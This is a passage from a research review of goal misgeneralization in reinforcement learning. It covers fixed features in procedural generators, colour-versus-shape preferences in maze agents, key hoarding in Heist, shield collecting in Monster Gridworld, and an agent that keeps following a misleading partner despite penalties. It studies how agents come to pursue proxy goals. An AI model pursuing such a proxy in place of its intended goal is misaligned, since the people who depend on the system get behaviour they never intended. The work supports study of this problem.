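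The reward code also makes some changes easier than others. A generator can move a coin without affecting the rules, but a second coin or a worthless one requires new rules for rewards and for the end of the level. The same pattern is visible across the field. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classified 55 environments by what differs between levels:

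| What varies | Number of environments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The state, such as the layout | 42 | 76% |
| The observation, such as colours | 29 | 53% |
| The reward function | 20 | 36% |
| The dynamics, such as friction | 19 | 35% |

Many environments vary more than one of these, but none varies the reward function alone. Procgen varies the state and the observation. Kirk and colleagues say the pattern is largely due to engineering, because it is usually easier to rearrange objects or change how they are drawn than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

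Varying the reward function is also difficult because a single policy has to do well in every level. If red coins give reward in some levels and yellow coins in others, the agent needs a cue showing which kind of level it is in. In Plunder, for example, the player has to sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones. The generator chooses which ships are which, and a target in the corner of the screen shows the colour to shoot at.

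Such cues can create fixed features of their own. In Jumper, a compass on the screen shows the direction and distance to a carrot, whose position varies. The compass is right in every level, so an agent that aims to bring the distance on the compass to zero earns the same reward as one that aims to get the carrot. Only a level with a faulty compass would distinguish the two goals.

Some changes also require designers to decide what goal they intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They called going to the gem goal misgeneralization only if the mouse was meant to collect lines, which the training reward does not determine. Moving the yellow coin in CoinRun requires no such decision, but a designer who adds red coins has to decide whether they count as coins.

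Finally, designers can vary only what they have thought of, and they are unlikely to find what they missed by looking at the generator's own levels. Someone who knew only CoinRun could look through a million levels without ever considering that a level might have two coins. Hilton and colleagues make a related point about measuring diversity. They write that one would need a distribution over levels from a wider class of games to say precisely in what sense CoinRun lacks variety in its pictures and rules.

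### Seeds and settings

Kirk and colleagues criticize purely procedural generation for a related reason. The researcher chooses only the seed, which carries no information about the level, so there is no reason to expect level 41 to be more like level 42 than like level 90,000. The researcher can therefore decide how many levels an agent trains on, but not what kind. Measuring how well an agent handles wider chasms, for example, would mean labelling the generated levels by hand or working through the generator's code.

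Their complaint is about hidden variation. Fixed features are a harder problem, because labelling does not help with them. Sorting 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels by the coin's position would produce only one group. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to move the coin.

The survey recommends combining generated content with factors researchers can set directly. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, the generator lays out the floors and the researcher can control the visual features. In MiniHack, the researcher can specify a whole level in a description language, or specify part of it and let the generator fill in the rest.

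Direct control also lets researchers test combinations. In an example from the survey, some training levels have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, while the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The agent sees low friction and low gravity, but never both together, so testing it with both at 0.5 shows whether it can combine what it has learned. Similarly, if the coin is moved in some levels and recoloured in others, the agent never sees a coin that is both moved and recoloured. Kirk and colleagues expect agents to handle such combinations more easily than values entirely outside the training range, where they see no reason to expect a standard agent to generalize correctly.

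*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) rewrote the code of all 16 Procgen games to expose more than 200 parameters, including episode length, the size of the visible region, reward values, the player's speed and the number of sections in a level. Researchers using the original suite could not request Leaper levels with a particular number of lanes. In C-Procgen, each parallel copy of a game can have its own settings, which can change between episodes, and researchers can read the values the generator chose. Each timestep takes about 10% longer to compute than in the original.

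Of the features in the inventory, C-Procgen clearly helps vary the view. It can also change how much a reward is worth, although this does not by itself separate the reward from the coin. None of Tan and colleagues' examples concerns the position, appearance or number of goal objects. They suggest using the parameters to build curricula, study rare situations and test agents in unfamiliar conditions, but they list the lack of a standard test protocol as a limitation.

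Exposing a generator's existing parameters does not add new ones. The number of platform sections is easy to expose because the generator already uses such a number, but if the code always places one coin, there may be no number of coins to expose. The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* has a similar limit, since it can reserve for testing only values that the games already generate at random.

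### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed a more general link between what a generator varies and what a network learns. They trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion timesteps and searched its network for features a person could understand, such as one that responds to saws. They found these mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, which detects where objects are. CoinRun's generator also randomizes the positions of objects. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form features people can understand for one kind of detail, such as whole objects, if and only if its training levels vary enough in that respect.

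The reasoning for "only if" is that training doesn't push a network to develop general features when memorized ones work just as well. They expect the "if" to hold often rather than always, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then independently judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told how many levels it had trained on. These are the averages:

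| Training levels | New levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability and performance on new levels rose together, though the judgements were noisy. One researcher scored an agent trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, and the other scored it at 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the critic's estimates changed, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

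If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why adding levels has so little effect on what the network learns about fixed features. Going from 100 to 100,000 levels makes the layouts far more diverse, but the game still draws them from the same handful of visual patterns. The network's features for these patterns seemed to be mostly memorized colour configurations. Training rewards such a network for tracking where the coin is, but puts little pressure on it to represent a coin as anything more than a few pixels of particular colours.

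But the hypothesis is about whether people can understand a network's features, and an agent can detect an object without pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, the number in the table's last row, and the agents still ran past the coin.

Adding variety does not always help either. Hilton and colleagues tried to get clearer pictures of what parts of the network respond to by retraining their agent with randomly generated artwork and by adding noise to the images, but neither made a noticeable difference. They suspect that the agent could still solve the game by picking out small configurations of pixels, and suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires. If the coin's picture varied, this would mean checking that the versions do not all share some small detail, such as a dark outline, that the network could use instead.

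### Whether fixed features matter

Most of these features are arguably harmless. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization occurs only if the proxy and the intended goal favor different behavior in the new environment. If every level the agent ever plays has one yellow coin, an agent that pursues yellow things will collect it every time. In the terms of Theorem 1, deployment then contains no distinguishing levels, so β is 0 and the guaranteed loss of β·C disappears. Kirk and colleagues also note that heavier randomization makes training harder and often means that agents need much more experience. No generator could vary everything, so it makes sense to hold constant the features that will never change in deployment.

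This is a good argument for any feature that will stay the same, but nobody can tell from the generator which features those are. The coin's position also seemed harmless until someone tested the agents on levels from a different generator.

How safe it is to assume a feature will stay fixed depends on why it is fixed. If the agent will only play CoinRun, all eight features in the table will hold. If training is meant to teach skills for use elsewhere, features fixed for the programmer's convenience are the least likely to hold. Outside games, there is often more than one target object, some are out of reach, and touching one does not end the episode. A feature that comes from the setting, such as gravity for a robot that will stay on Earth, is much safer to leave fixed.

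Changing a fixed feature does harm only if the agent has come to rely on it, and there is little evidence on how often agents do. Langosco and colleagues changed the position of the goal object in two games, its appearance in a third experiment and the proportions of objects in a fourth, and they report goal misgeneralization in all four. But they designed these experiments to demonstrate it, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a feature picked at random from the table.

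Even if each feature is probably harmless, the chance that at least one causes trouble can be substantial. If, to use made-up numbers, each of the eight has an independent 5% chance of both changing in deployment and being one the agent relies on, the chance that at least one causes trouble is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Some of that risk is easier to remove than the rest. For example, the coin can be redrawn without changing the layout, rules or solvability of any level.

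## When the goal object always looks the same

If a goal object looks the same in every level, an agent can find it by either its colour or its shape, wherever it is placed. Researchers have tested which feature agents follow by training them in mazes and then offering them objects that match the training goal only in colour or only in shape. Agents favoured colour in one set of experiments and shape in another.

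### A yellow gem or a red line

In their second Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line. The generator placed it at random, so no corner or direction predicted the reward. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

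With 102 cases, the 89% figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the preference. The figure leaves out mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, but the paper doesn't mention excluding mazes where the gem is on the way to the line. Standard Procgen mazes have only one route between any two squares, so in those mazes an agent heading for the line would still reach the gem first. If the count includes them, 89% is somewhat too high.

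The agent also could not always see the objects in the maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined the original code and images. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object was visible, it covered between one and four pixels, hardly enough to show a shape. An agent looking for lines would often have found none, and might then have come across the gem by accident.

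### Three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game without these flaws. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without touching the other. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours and checked that the shapes stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

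Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random one took 96, so episode length can be used to tell whether an agent is still competent. Agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treat choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

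Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply learned "go to yellow things", the colour of the line should not have mattered.

The explanation lies in how the image reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. There is no separate grid for yellow, which is a mixture of red and green. These are the values for each object:

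| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

The yellow line stands out equally well in the red and green channels against a black background, where every value is 0, so an agent can find it using either channel. Suppose an agent has learned to use only the green channel. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it detects the gem but not the line, so it goes to the gem. In a maze with a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both. An agent that uses only the red channel would not detect the green line.

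Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line over the gem relied on the green channel. This fits, but it implies that shape matters more than their summary suggests. Reliance on one channel can explain why an agent ignores an object it cannot detect, but the gem is as bright as the line in the green channel, so these agents could detect both. An agent that reliably picks the line must therefore have learned something about what a line looks like.

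Two further experiments support the role of the channels. The original backgrounds are textures whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, which could make one channel more useful than another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When they tested these agents with a red line against a green one, about as many preferred red as green, though a good number had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. If an agent prefers the green line because it relies on the green channel, it should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences were related in this way across the 100 agents, and in a regression the first accounted for a little over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

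Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the agents could only use that channel to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but about half chose the gem, and they have no explanation for this. The yellow line's green component may have put some agents off. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid blue and green lines, perhaps because they took them for walls.

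### The same training, different goals

Which channel an agent relies on depends on the random seed. Two agents trained with the same procedure can solve ordinary mazes equally well, yet one goes to the green line and the other to the yellow gem. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well.

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. This is compatible with the differences found among the 100 agents in the simpler mazes. Most of those agents also agreed when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line on textured backgrounds, and their differences appeared only when the line was green. Agreement between seeds on one test is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned the same goal.

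To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has a value of 255 in all three color channels, so agents can detect it in more ways. Each agent faced 11 pairs of objects. One agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when both lines were in a single channel.

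Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier. This estimate is rough, because one case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. They also found their outliers by searching through thousands of results, and they dismiss one, an agent with circular colour preferences, as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent-439 is harder to dismiss, because a strong preference over 1,000 levels cannot be sampling noise.

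### Twelve goals and 276 pairs

The colour-channel study used a few training goals and many seeds. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents on many goals, with one seed for each training history.

The mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the generator discards any maze with unreachable squares. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible objects. It looks the same throughout each training stage, which lasts 3 million steps. Twelve agents trained for a single stage. Eight copies of each then trained for a second stage, one for each red or black goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

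For the test, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Every object gets one score V for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference:

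P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

No set of scores would fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the remaining quarter. They predicted the more frequent choice correctly in 89.73% of cases, leaving out pairs where the agent chose both objects about equally often. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with distractors (extra objects that earn no reward). It shows that an agent's choices are consistent with each other, but predicting them from the agent's training is a separate and harder problem.

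On average, shape affected these choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the results differed greatly between objects. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things, and the diamond shape had only a weak effect on its choices.

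The two-stage agents also kept some of what they had learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new one weak. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new goal by going to red objects, so learning about crosses would have helped it little.

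### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It ignores the network's 4.8 million parameters and describes each agent with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. A list φ of zeros and ones records which features an object has. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · S w

S is a 10-by-10 table that describes how easily agents learn each feature and how learning one affects another. All agents share the same S. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

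p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

and otherwise reaches nothing. With two objects, each has a weight of e^v, "nothing" has a weight of 1, and dividing by the total gives the probabilities.

The model simulates training by changing w in small steps that increase p plus a bonus for randomness, τ·h(p). Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when p is one half, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Each step changes w in proportion to

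(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The last factor sets the direction, which depends only on the goal's features. The first factor shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ, and learning then stops. In geometric terms, each stage of training moves w by the shortest route to the nearest point where the current goal has a value of 1/τ. The next stage starts from there.

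A simplified example shows how this produces the observed effects. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that they do not affect each other, that w starts at zero and that 1/τ is 1.4. Training on a red diamond has to raise the object's value from 0 to 1.4, and it does so by adding 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamond. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 0.7 because of red, so only 0.7 is missing:

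| After training on | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

After the second stage, the agent still values diamonds, values red more than before, and values crosses half as much as an agent trained only on the red cross does. Reversing the two stages swaps the values of diamonds and crosses.

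In reality, some features are easier to learn than others. Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices. From their estimates, one can work out how the value of a goal divides between its colour and its shape after a single stage of training, again assuming that w starts at zero:

| Training goal | Share of value from colour | Share of value from shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
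| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Black diamond | 36% | 64% |

The model thus reproduces the difference between agents trained on the red cross and those trained on the red diamond. Whether an agent prefers colour or shape depends on which colour and shape it learned together.

Brown and Young compared the predicted and observed frequencies of the three outcomes (first object, second object, neither) for all 298 agents. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

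| Prediction method | Fitted numbers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0 | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 57 | 0.204 |
| Model in which features do not affect each other | 12 | 0.177 |
| Model ignoring the order of the stages | 57 | 0.153 |
| Full model | 57 | 0.151 |
| Separate feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| Separate object values fitted to each agent's choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

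The last two rows show limits on how low the error could go, because they use each agent's observed choices instead of predicting them from its training. The full model achieves most of the possible reduction in error with 57 parameters in total for all the agents. Its error rises only slightly, to 0.153, for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

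The full model correctly identifies which object an agent prefers for 88% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. This falls to 79% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. Training order matters less than the worked example suggests, since the model without it does almost as well. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

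The single seed for each training history is a more important limitation, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Averages over many agents should be fairly safe, as Brown and Young argue. But the red cross and red diamond results each come from one agent, and another seed might have changed them. Some of the model's remaining error may also come from differences between seeds, which the training history can't predict.

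### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing earlier work that found such networks classify objects by shape more than by colour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents that went for the yellow gem also had convolutional networks.

Work on image classification has often found the opposite preference. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on 64×64 images of simple objects on a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, so a network could use any of them. They then tested the networks on images where these features indicated different labels. Three very different types of network, one of them convolutional, relied mainly on colour across ten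 runs with different initial weights. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size.

Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour features with short descriptions, because many more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complex ones. Colour is simpler than shape in this sense, since a network can read a colour from a single pixel but has to compare several to recognize a shape. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar preference, and suggests that it arises because networks learn the simpler cue in fewer rounds of training. When the simpler cue was sometimes misleading, the network began to use the more abstract one as well.

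The maze studies differ in several ways that could change which feature is easier:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Network | IMPALA, without memory | IMPALA, without memory | Nature-CNN |
| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | Black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring |
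| More influential feature | Colour | Colour channel, with some role for shape | Shape, on average |

Object size probably matters in the original experiment, where a line and a gem could each shrink to a few pixels. It does not explain the difference between the other two studies, since both used objects large enough to show their shapes.

The choice of colours may matter more. Yellow shares the red channel with red and the green channel with green, so a red or green test object can be either fully visible or invisible to an agent that relies on one channel. Red and blue share no channel. The background also matters. On a white floor, a red cross would look dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue cross would look dark in the red and green ones. An agent that relied on the green channel could not tell them apart, and would seem to be following shape. If this conjecture is right, relying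 on one channel could look like a preference for colour in one game and for shape in another.

The type of test also matters. Offering an agent a gem and a red line shows which feature it follows when the two conflict, but not how much it relies on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises this problem for image classifiers, which many researchers believed to rely on texture because of forced-choice tests. It weakens one feature at a time and measures how much performance falls. It found that the classifiers depended mostly on local shape, and that the balance between shape, colour and texture varied a good deal between everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. A comparable test in a maze would offer only a red line. An agent that relies on the green channel should wander as if the maze were empty, while one that has learned the shape in the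 red channel should go straight to the line.

No experiment has changed the colours, image size and network one at a time, so the reason for the disagreement is still unknown. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the training levels alone whether an agent will follow colour or shape. Brown and Young's model can predict a good deal, but only after they have estimated S from the choices of many similar agents. Those estimates reflect one type of network and one way of drawing the maze, so a new game would probably need new estimates.

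### Which feature the designer meant

Going to the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, and the training reward doesn't show whether they did. Brown and Young avoid this question by studying "goal generalisation", which covers whatever an agent goes on to pursue, whether or not the designers wanted it.

The designers might also have meant the combination, a yellow line. Both test objects would then be wrong, and the agent should go to neither. A test that makes the agent choose one of two objects cannot detect this goal, but Brown and Young's test can, because they count the episodes in which the agent reaches nothing. Their agents left most unfamiliar objects alone.

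Designers who know what they want can build it into the training levels. If the goal is a red cross and only its shape should matter, they can add a red ring that earns nothing. In Brown and Young's model, when features do not affect each other, each training step then changes the three features in these proportions:

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Cross | + (1 − p_goal) |
| Ring | − p_ring |
| Red | + (1 − p_goal − p_ring) |

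Here p_goal and p_ring are the probabilities that the agent goes to the cross and to the ring. The value of red rises only while the agent sometimes reaches neither object. Once the agent always reaches one or the other, it learns only to tell crosses from rings. The full model, fitted only to agents trained without distractors, also predicted the choices of agents trained with them. Its error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 when assuming equal probabilities.

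But even a red ring only makes shape more useful than colour. The cross is still red in every level, so an agent may fail to notice a blue one. To teach the agent that colour is irrelevant, the designers would have to vary the cross's colour as well.

The right choice also depends on the object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently around school buses that are red instead of yellow. The car should recognise the bus by its shape and disregard its colour. But it needs colour to read a traffic light, and a network with a general bias towards shape would be worse at telling the colours apart.

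## Fixed proportions, episode lengths and partners

Besides an object's position or appearance, a generator can fix how many objects of each kind a level has, how long an episode lasts and how another player behaves. In each of the games below, the mazes or maps varied while one such feature stayed the same, and the agents came to depend on it.

### Twice as many chests as keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted Keys and Chests from Heist, Procgen's maze game with keys and locks. The idea came from a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett. As in the later gridworld version, opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests give a reward. The agent's keys appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the image.

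The generator built a new maze for each training level, but there were always twice as many chests as keys. For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportion. The agent then made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, leaving chests unopened.

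Running right in CoinRun earned the full reward in every training level. Collecting keys earns nothing unless the agent also visits chests, so it is a less complete substitute for the intended goal. But the rules of the game still tie the two closely together:

chests opened ≤ the smaller of (keys collected, chests in the maze)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key lets the agent open one more chest. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first five keys do. An agent that values a key for the chest it will open would behave the same in training as an agent that values every key equally. To recognize a surplus key, the agent would have to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain, which it never needed to do in training.

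Picking up a key brings no reward, but it raises the return the agent can expect, so a good critic should raise its value estimate and PPO should make key collecting more probable. Agents learn any task with intermediate steps this way. This way of learning goes wrong only when the step stops being useful and the agent hasn't learned what made it useful.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests. The training mazes contain fewer keys than chests, so this can be true only in the sense that the agent can collect any key it reaches but needs a key to open a chest.

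The agent may also have learned to collect keys before opening chests, without valuing keys for their own sake. In training, this order would have lowered the discounted reward only slightly, because the delay was short. A learned order explains less well why the agent, in some episodes, kept pursuing keys already in its inventory, but that behavior may have another cause. When chests are plentiful, the inventory soon empties, so the agent would seldom have seen a row of unused keys during training, whereas in the reversed mazes the surplus keys stay on the screen until the end.

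### Twenty-five steps with monsters

Monster Gridworld, one of the games in the paper by Shah and colleagues, is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gives a reward of -1. If the agent is carrying a shield, there is no penalty, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

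Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200. The same generator produced the starting grids for every agent, and only the training episode length differed. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. This regularity comes from the episode limit and the time an agent needs to destroy five monsters, not from the generator's code.

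For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, and in the videos they still pick up shields when no monsters are left on the grid. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random.

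The agents with short training saw the whole grid, so they could tell when no monsters were left, whereas a CoinRun agent may have no coin on its screen. They had also received rewards for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would have lost little in training, because there was nearly always a monster to use them on. The agents' behaviour fell between the two extremes, since they collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent with a fixed preference for shields would have.

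The team had the mechanism in mind from the start and had to adjust the game quite a bit to produce this result, one author recalls in *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum discussion of the paper. In one version, the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agents wandered without much planning, possibly because apples and shields were so dense that planning gained them little. The experiment is good evidence that a short episode can cause this failure, but because the team adjusted the game to produce it, the experiment is poor evidence of how often the failure would occur.

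In a related game, Tree Gridworld, the feature stayed fixed for as long as the agent was incompetent. The grid has room for ten trees, and chopping one down gives a reward of 1. When n trees are left, and n is less than ten, a new one appears with probability

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a tree growing back is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent trained in one continuous run in each copy of the game, with no episodes or resets. At first, it was so clumsy that the grid was usually full, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared most of the grids and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few were left. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability to zero, trees never grew back in a cleared grid.

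Tree Gridworld is a debatable case of goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still learning and corrected itself. But a designer who checked the early training data would have found that nearly all the grids were full of trees, and might have concluded that scarcity was not worth testing.

### A partner who was always right

The best of these examples was unintentional. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from a partner within a single episode. The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that it is not told. The first sphere it enters gives a reward of 1, and each later sphere gives 1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. The order works in both directions, so with n spheres a randomly guessed order is right with probability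 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

The partner is a scripted bot that has access to the order. The agent is rewarded only for its own visits, not for staying near the bot. But an additional training objective makes its network predict where the bot is, which focuses the network on the bot. The agent has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input.

The training tasks were highly varied:

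| Part of the task | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Landscape | Size, bumpiness and density of obstacles varied |
| Spheres | Positions, colours and correct order varied |
| Partner's movement | Speed varied, and the bot disappeared and returned at varying rates |
| Partner's knowledge | The bot always knew the correct order |

To decide how hard to make the tasks, Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent was learning from its partner:

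CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the bot's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the bot is present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that ignores the bot gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the bot leaves gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers the order gets about 1. The training system widened the range of tasks when this measure was high and narrowed it again when the measure fell too low.

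In a small, flat world with four spheres, no obstacles and fixed difficulty, the agent eventually stopped needing its partner, a bot. It first learned to follow the bot and then to remember the order. Later it began trying orders itself and using the rewards to find the correct one, and the measure fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. When the world grew larger as the agent improved, the agent did not reach this last stage.

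Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted this outcome because they were studying how agents learn from others, but it also points to a risk of leaving features fixed. Larger worlds presumably made it slower to try out orders alone, while following the bot still worked just as well. Varying one part of a task can therefore make an agent depend more on a part that stays fixed.

The trained agent copied its partner faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle it made went in the direction the bot had shown. It could also work out and remember the right order with up to 30% random noise in the bot's movements, although it had never encountered a noisy bot. But when the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues list this among their agent's limitations and call it unsurprising, since training had included only near-perfect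 experts.

Shah and colleagues then tested the same agent more systematically with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to an incorrect next sphere. They used worlds with five spheres and obstacles, and ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than a random policy. Moving at random or doing nothing usually scores 0 or 1. Under the game's rules, an agent that followed an anti-expert through ten spheres would score −8, gaining 1 for the first sphere and losing 1 for each of the other nine. The agent kept following even though it received each penalty as an input.

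Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they did not design this failure, and the forum discussion confirms that it occurred without any effort to induce it. This failure is therefore better evidence than Monster Gridworld that agents can fail this way without anyone tuning a game to make them.

This could still be a missing skill rather than a wrong goal. The definition by Shah and colleagues requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agent could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, so it may not have known how to find the order by itself. Shah and colleagues reply, in effect, that the agent could see the penalties, but this doesn't show that it knew how to use that information. Still, the agent would have scored better by standing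 still than by following, and it could surely do that. It also behaved quite differently when its skills did fail. With its view flipped vertically, it got stuck near the edge of the map.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a wider range of partners, including noisy ones and ones with other objectives, hoping the agent learns whom to follow. That should be fairly easy to arrange in this game, because the program has the correct order whatever the bot does, so the rewards would stay accurate with a misleading partner. The mix would need some care, because if most partners were misleading, the agent might learn to ignore them all.

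### Expressions with two unknowns

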